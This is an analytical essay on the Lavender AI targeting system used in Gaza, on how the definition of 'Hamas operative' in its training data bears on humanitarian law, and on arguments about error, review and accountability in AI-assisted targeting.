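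Noah Sylvia, who wrote the RUSI analysis, called the facts of +972's reporting "contentious" and said that outsiders could not fully judge them without access to the IDF's systems. But he thought the large number of targets struck made it more likely that people were not examining each one thoroughly. He later gave a milder description in the 2025 yearbook of IEMed, a Mediterranean policy institute, writing that Lavender helped to create profiles of people, which the military then analysed before any strike.

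Checking the claim about civil defence workers would not require full access. The IDF would need to disclose only which categories of people its developers entered as "Hamas operatives", how many people were in each, and whether it used the same dataset after 7 October.

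## How is the claim used in arguments about error in AI targeting?

Including a firefighter on Lavender's list is a mistake only if the law forbids the army to attack him. Most writers who cite the claim about the training data assume that it does. They are right about firefighters who only fight fires, but the law is less settled on some of the other people Hamas employs.

### Whom an army may attack

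International humanitarian law protects civilians from direct attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". This rule is hard to apply to armed groups, because their members often wear no uniform and keep ordinary jobs. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 *Interpretive Guidance* on direct participation proposed that a person belongs to an armed group only if he has a "continuous combat function", a lasting role of taking a direct part in the fighting. An act counts as direct participation if it is likely to harm the enemy's military or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or property, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. Under this test, a man who launches rockets for the group is a member, but one who only recruits or raises money for it is not.

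Some military lawyers consider the ICRC's test too narrow. Kenneth Watkin, formerly the Canadian military's chief lawyer, objected that an enemy may attack an army's cook at any time but, under this test, may not attack an armed group's cook. The IDF's stated test, which covers anyone who belongs to an organised armed group, would probably include a cook in Hamas's military wing. But neither test covers a firefighter who works for a government ministry and has no role in that wing.

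Israel's Supreme Court drew a similar line in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings. It held that someone who sells food or medicine to fighters, or gives them general logistical help, takes only an indirect part in hostilities. One of Abraham's sources wondered about a man who draws no Hamas salary but helps the group "with all sorts of things". Under the ruling, whether that man takes a direct part in hostilities depends on the kind of help he gives.

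The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also specifically requires armies to respect and protect civil defence workers. They lose this protection only if they commit acts harmful to the enemy outside their proper tasks, and then only after a warning. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but rescue workers are also civilians under customary law, which binds every state. A rescue worker who also fights for Hamas's military wing can become a lawful target because of the fighting. His job and salary are not evidence that he fights, so a payroll record could not justify labelling him an operative.

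The Protocol also requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, though the law sets no percentage at which doubt ends. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign against autonomous weapons, cites this rule against Lavender, while accepting that Lavender is a data-processing system and not an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch argues that scoring a whole population creates presumptions that people are military targets, when the law presumes the opposite. Scoring alone does not reverse the legal presumption, since a person with a low score can still be treated as a civilian. Officers reverse it when they accept a score above the threshold as sufficient, and Abraham's sources said their superiors essentially asked them to treat Lavender's decision as an order.

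### Gaza's police

The legal status of Gaza's police has been in dispute since 27 December 2008, when Israel began a three-week war with airstrikes on police stations. In a July 2009 report, the Israeli government argued that Hamas had given its police a combat role. It cited a study that classified more than 90% of the policemen killed as fighters or members of armed groups.

A UN fact-finding mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone reached a different conclusion that September. It estimated that Israeli forces had killed about 240 policemen during the war. The mission agreed that many policemen came from among Hamas's supporters or from armed groups, but found that the force was a civilian law-enforcement agency and that the men killed on the first day were not taking a direct part in hostilities. It accepted that individual policemen might also belong to an armed group,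 which would make them lawful targets.

Developers could have satisfied both sides by labelling a policeman an operative only when separate evidence tied him to an armed group. If they labelled policemen operatives because of their job, they would have had to rely on Israel's view of the force as a whole. That view rests on the police's alleged role in combat, so it does not extend to firefighters.

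Whether a marked person is an error can therefore change without any change in the facts about him:

| Person marked | Definition: works for Hamas in any role | Definition: belongs to the military wing | Definition: has a continuous combat function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a rocket crew | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The military wing's cook | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Policeman with no role in the military wing | Correct | Error | Error |
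| Firefighter with no role in the military wing | Correct | Error | Error |
| Shopkeeper who uses his phone like a firefighter | Error | Error | Error |

The shopkeeper, an error on every definition, is the kind of person Abraham's source worried about.

### The definition as a source of error

In her Lieber Institute commentary, Andersin argues that systems like Lavender are only as reliable as their labels, and that a wider definition of "Hamas operative" undermines the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. The legal point is sound, because an army cannot make a firefighter a lawful target by calling him an operative. Her evidence for the wider definition is B.'s remark about the people who appeared on the list, which may only describe the effect of a lower threshold. An army can fix a low threshold by raising it, but to fix loose labels it has to relabel the training data and retrain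 the system.

The commentary condenses a longer journal article, so the two are not independent. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, does discuss the training data but broadens the claim. She writes that the data included police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and residents who shared a militant's name. According to the Lavender article, the system sometimes marked these people by mistake. Of these groups, the article's quoted source mentions only civil defence workers when discussing training.

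In the same paragraph, Andersin writes that the developers had sampled only lawful targets, which is hard to reconcile with a dataset containing militants' relatives. She bases this on a 2021 report that the IDF lacked data to teach a targeting system what is not a target. Positive-unlabelled learning is designed for training without confirmed negative examples, and the lack of confirmed civilians in the data is not evidence of whether the people labelled as operatives were fighters.

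*From Democracies to Autocracies* confuses the definition of an operative with the clues, or features, used to find one. Its example of Lavender's "lack of tight definitions" is people who change phones and addresses every few months, but those changes are clues. Developers could define an operative strictly, as a sworn member of the military wing, and still search for him with poor clues such as a new phone.

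The best reply to this argument is that a military may search more broadly than it attacks. An intelligence database can reasonably include policemen, since some may belong to armed groups, as long as an analyst applies the legal test before anyone orders a strike. That would excuse a broad list, but it would excuse training a system to treat everyone on the list as an example of a militant only if the later check was good enough to remove the people the system wrongly added.

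### Whether reviewers could catch it

Andersin gives several reasons to doubt that analysts could catch errors that come from the training data. People tend to trust automated recommendations, especially when they are short of time, and a constant flow of new targets encourages them to act. Analysts also cannot see the developers' choices, so they cannot tell when a person's score is high because the training data included rescue workers. She therefore wants users to know what labels the developers used. She suggests that the general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians may require developers to check their training data, though she concedes that lawyers have not settled how this duty applies to such systems.

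Andersin still sees a use for review. She asks armies to slow down, to consider restricting these systems where many civilians are present, and to have a person assess each target's legal status. Such a legal assessment would work better against a bad label than her argument about hidden choices implies. An analyst who asked for evidence of a role in the military wing would find none for a firefighter or the shopkeeper, and could remove both from the target list without knowing how Lavender was trained.

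A reviewer who shares the developers' definition would approve the firefighter, however long the review took. A reviewer who only checks that the target's voice is male would approve both men. Andersin cites an Israeli official who said in 2023, before the war, that preparing a target took minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review". A few minutes might be enough to look up a man's employer, but hardly enough to investigate whether he also fights.

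Her article also multiplies the 10 percent error rate by 37,000 to get 3,700 people "unlawfully targeted", assuming that the army attacked everyone on the list. One problem is that this applies the result of one early check to the whole list. Another is that the error rate does not show how many attacks were unlawful. An attack on a misidentified civilian may be lawful if the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target, and killing too many bystanders may make an attack on a real fighter unlawful. The article's separate example about facial recognition also contains an arithmetic error. A false positive rate of 0.1 percent among 200,000 people gives 200 errors, not 2,000.

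### Whether harm is part of the method

In their 2026 paper *Automating civilian harm*, which they discuss in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Rehak and Woodcock argue more broadly that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. They reason that some civilians will always resemble known militants, so an army that attacks everyone above the threshold will predictably attack civilians.

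This argument holds even if every known case was a confirmed militant, as Rehak assumes. But *AI as moral red herring in warfare* (Rehak, 2026), the summary of a conference talk, goes much further and calls civilian harm "the actual goal of such systems". Predictable errors are not evidence of a goal, and B.'s complaint that bombing civil defence workers and policemen was a waste of bombs would be odd if the purpose was to harm civilians.

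Human Rights Watch has a narrower objection. It considers positive-unlabelled learning inadequate for informing decisions about lawful targets because the algorithm's criteria do not come from humanitarian law. Clues don't have to be legal criteria, though, as long as they aren't treated as proof. Police may use phone records to find a suspect even though owning a phone is not part of the crime.

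"Mistakes were treated statistically," one officer who used Lavender told the journalist Yuval Abraham. He said the protocol was to go ahead even without knowing that the machine was right about a particular man, because "statistically it's fine". But the legal rule that a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt applies to each individual, and a list that is 90 percent accurate does not remove the doubt about any one person on it. This is a better argument against the reported practice than any claim about hidden goals.

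### Whether error is the wrong thing to count

Ben Daniel, writing in +972 Magazine on 30 November 2026, thinks the harm came from the scale of the bombing and the permissive rules behind it, which the concern with mistakes misses. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an army bombs the homes of 1,000 supposed junior operatives, 100 of whom are not operatives, and each strike kills its target and two bystanders, which is far below the reported Israeli limit. A system that made no mistakes would spare the 100 men and the 200 bystanders killed with them, but 1,800 bystanders would still die.

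The choice of weapons added to the danger. Abraham's sources said the army preferred unguided bombs for junior targets, to save expensive ones for more important people. One source had personally authorised strikes on hundreds of private homes of alleged junior operatives. Better training data for Lavender would not have changed these policies.

Ben Daniel is right that correct labels would have left most of the harm in place, but the labels still matter. A broader definition lengthens the list of targets, and in this campaign a longer list meant more homes to bomb. The definition also affects how the law treats harm to bystanders. The law allows an attack only if the expected civilian harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Killing a firefighter who has no military role brings no such advantage, so nothing can justify the deaths of his family, whereas killing a fighter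 brings an advantage that a commander can weigh against the harm to civilians.

### The case for such systems

Neustein (2026) calls the automation a "mechanical necessity" in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, an opinion piece for Israel National News. She argues that Israel had hostages to recover and several fronts to defend while its allies pressed it to finish quickly. Analysts could not have produced tens of thousands of targets by hand in a few weeks, she says, so without Lavender the army would have had to flatten whole areas. She adds that people who choose targets also have prejudices and make systematic errors. She does not discuss the training labels.

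Neustein's defence conflicts with the IDF's, because she describes Lavender as turning mass intelligence into "actionable targets", while the IDF says it is a database that does not identify terrorists. She also says the aim was to break Hamas's command structure and force the release of the hostages, which fits badly with the fact that most of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were supposed junior operatives. One officer called such people "garbage targets". Neustein does not consider that the army could have kept its earlier policy of bombing only senior commanders in their homes. In its 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch also rejects the appeal to time pressure where a military has deliberately shortened the time available.

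An intelligence officer gave Abraham a more candid defence. He thought verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time, but verifying a junior militant was not: "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target." He accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person and kill civilians. Every army makes some allowance for error, and the law requires only feasible precautions. But the officer was describing how much effort a junior target deserved, and a check can still be feasible when a commander would rather spend the time elsewhere.

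AI targeting has a better legal case in principle. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) argues that existing law can cope with such systems and that careful use could spare civilians. RUSI also accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions by combining intelligence. Andersin notes an argument that armies with facial recognition may have a duty to use it, since they must do everything feasible to verify a target. She adds that the technology can establish who a man is, but not whether attacking him is lawful.

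This defence depends on a comparison with human analysts, and nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender. If those analysts were wrong more than one time in ten, a well-trained system with proper review could save lives. The claim about training matters more to this defence than to Ben Daniel's argument, because a system that has learned the wrong category may repeat the mistake across an entire population, faster than any group of analysts could.

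### The school in Minab

At the end of February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had blamed outdated intelligence about the site, where the school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. The strike added to scrutiny of the American military's use of AI, and Lavender became a common comparison. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

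Writers had already begun to discuss Lavender alongside American systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper from the month of the strike, treats it as one of the most notable cases, then discusses Titan, a truck with targeting software that Palantir supplies to the US Army. The paper says Lavender ranks people by the likelihood that they "pose a threat". Abraham's sources instead described a score for membership. B. said that the civil defence workers on his list did not really endanger soldiers, so a system that measured threat should have ranked them low.

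The comparison with Minab is weak when it comes to training data. Lavender marks people, and in Gaza the military used a different system, the Gospel, to find buildings. Everyone agrees that a working school is not a military target, so a military that lists one as part of a base has made a factual error and can correct the record. Someone who labels a firefighter a "Hamas operative" may know his name, job and employer correctly, so correcting the label means changing a decision about who counts as an operative.

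The errors also spread differently. An outdated entry in a target file endangers the people in one building, while a wrong label in training data can raise the scores of thousands of people whose names the developers never saw. The two cases would be more alike if a military used old files that still listed schools as bases to train a system for finding buildings, because the system might then select other schools. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), which summarises a study by the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, covers both people and buildings. It warns that a biased system may mistake civilians and civilian objects for threats or miss them altogether.

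Lavender is a better precedent for the last check before a strike. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, whether a man or a building. A recent photograph might have shown that the building was a school, and asking about the man's job might show that he is a firefighter. Only the second check also requires the checker to know that a firefighter is a civilian.
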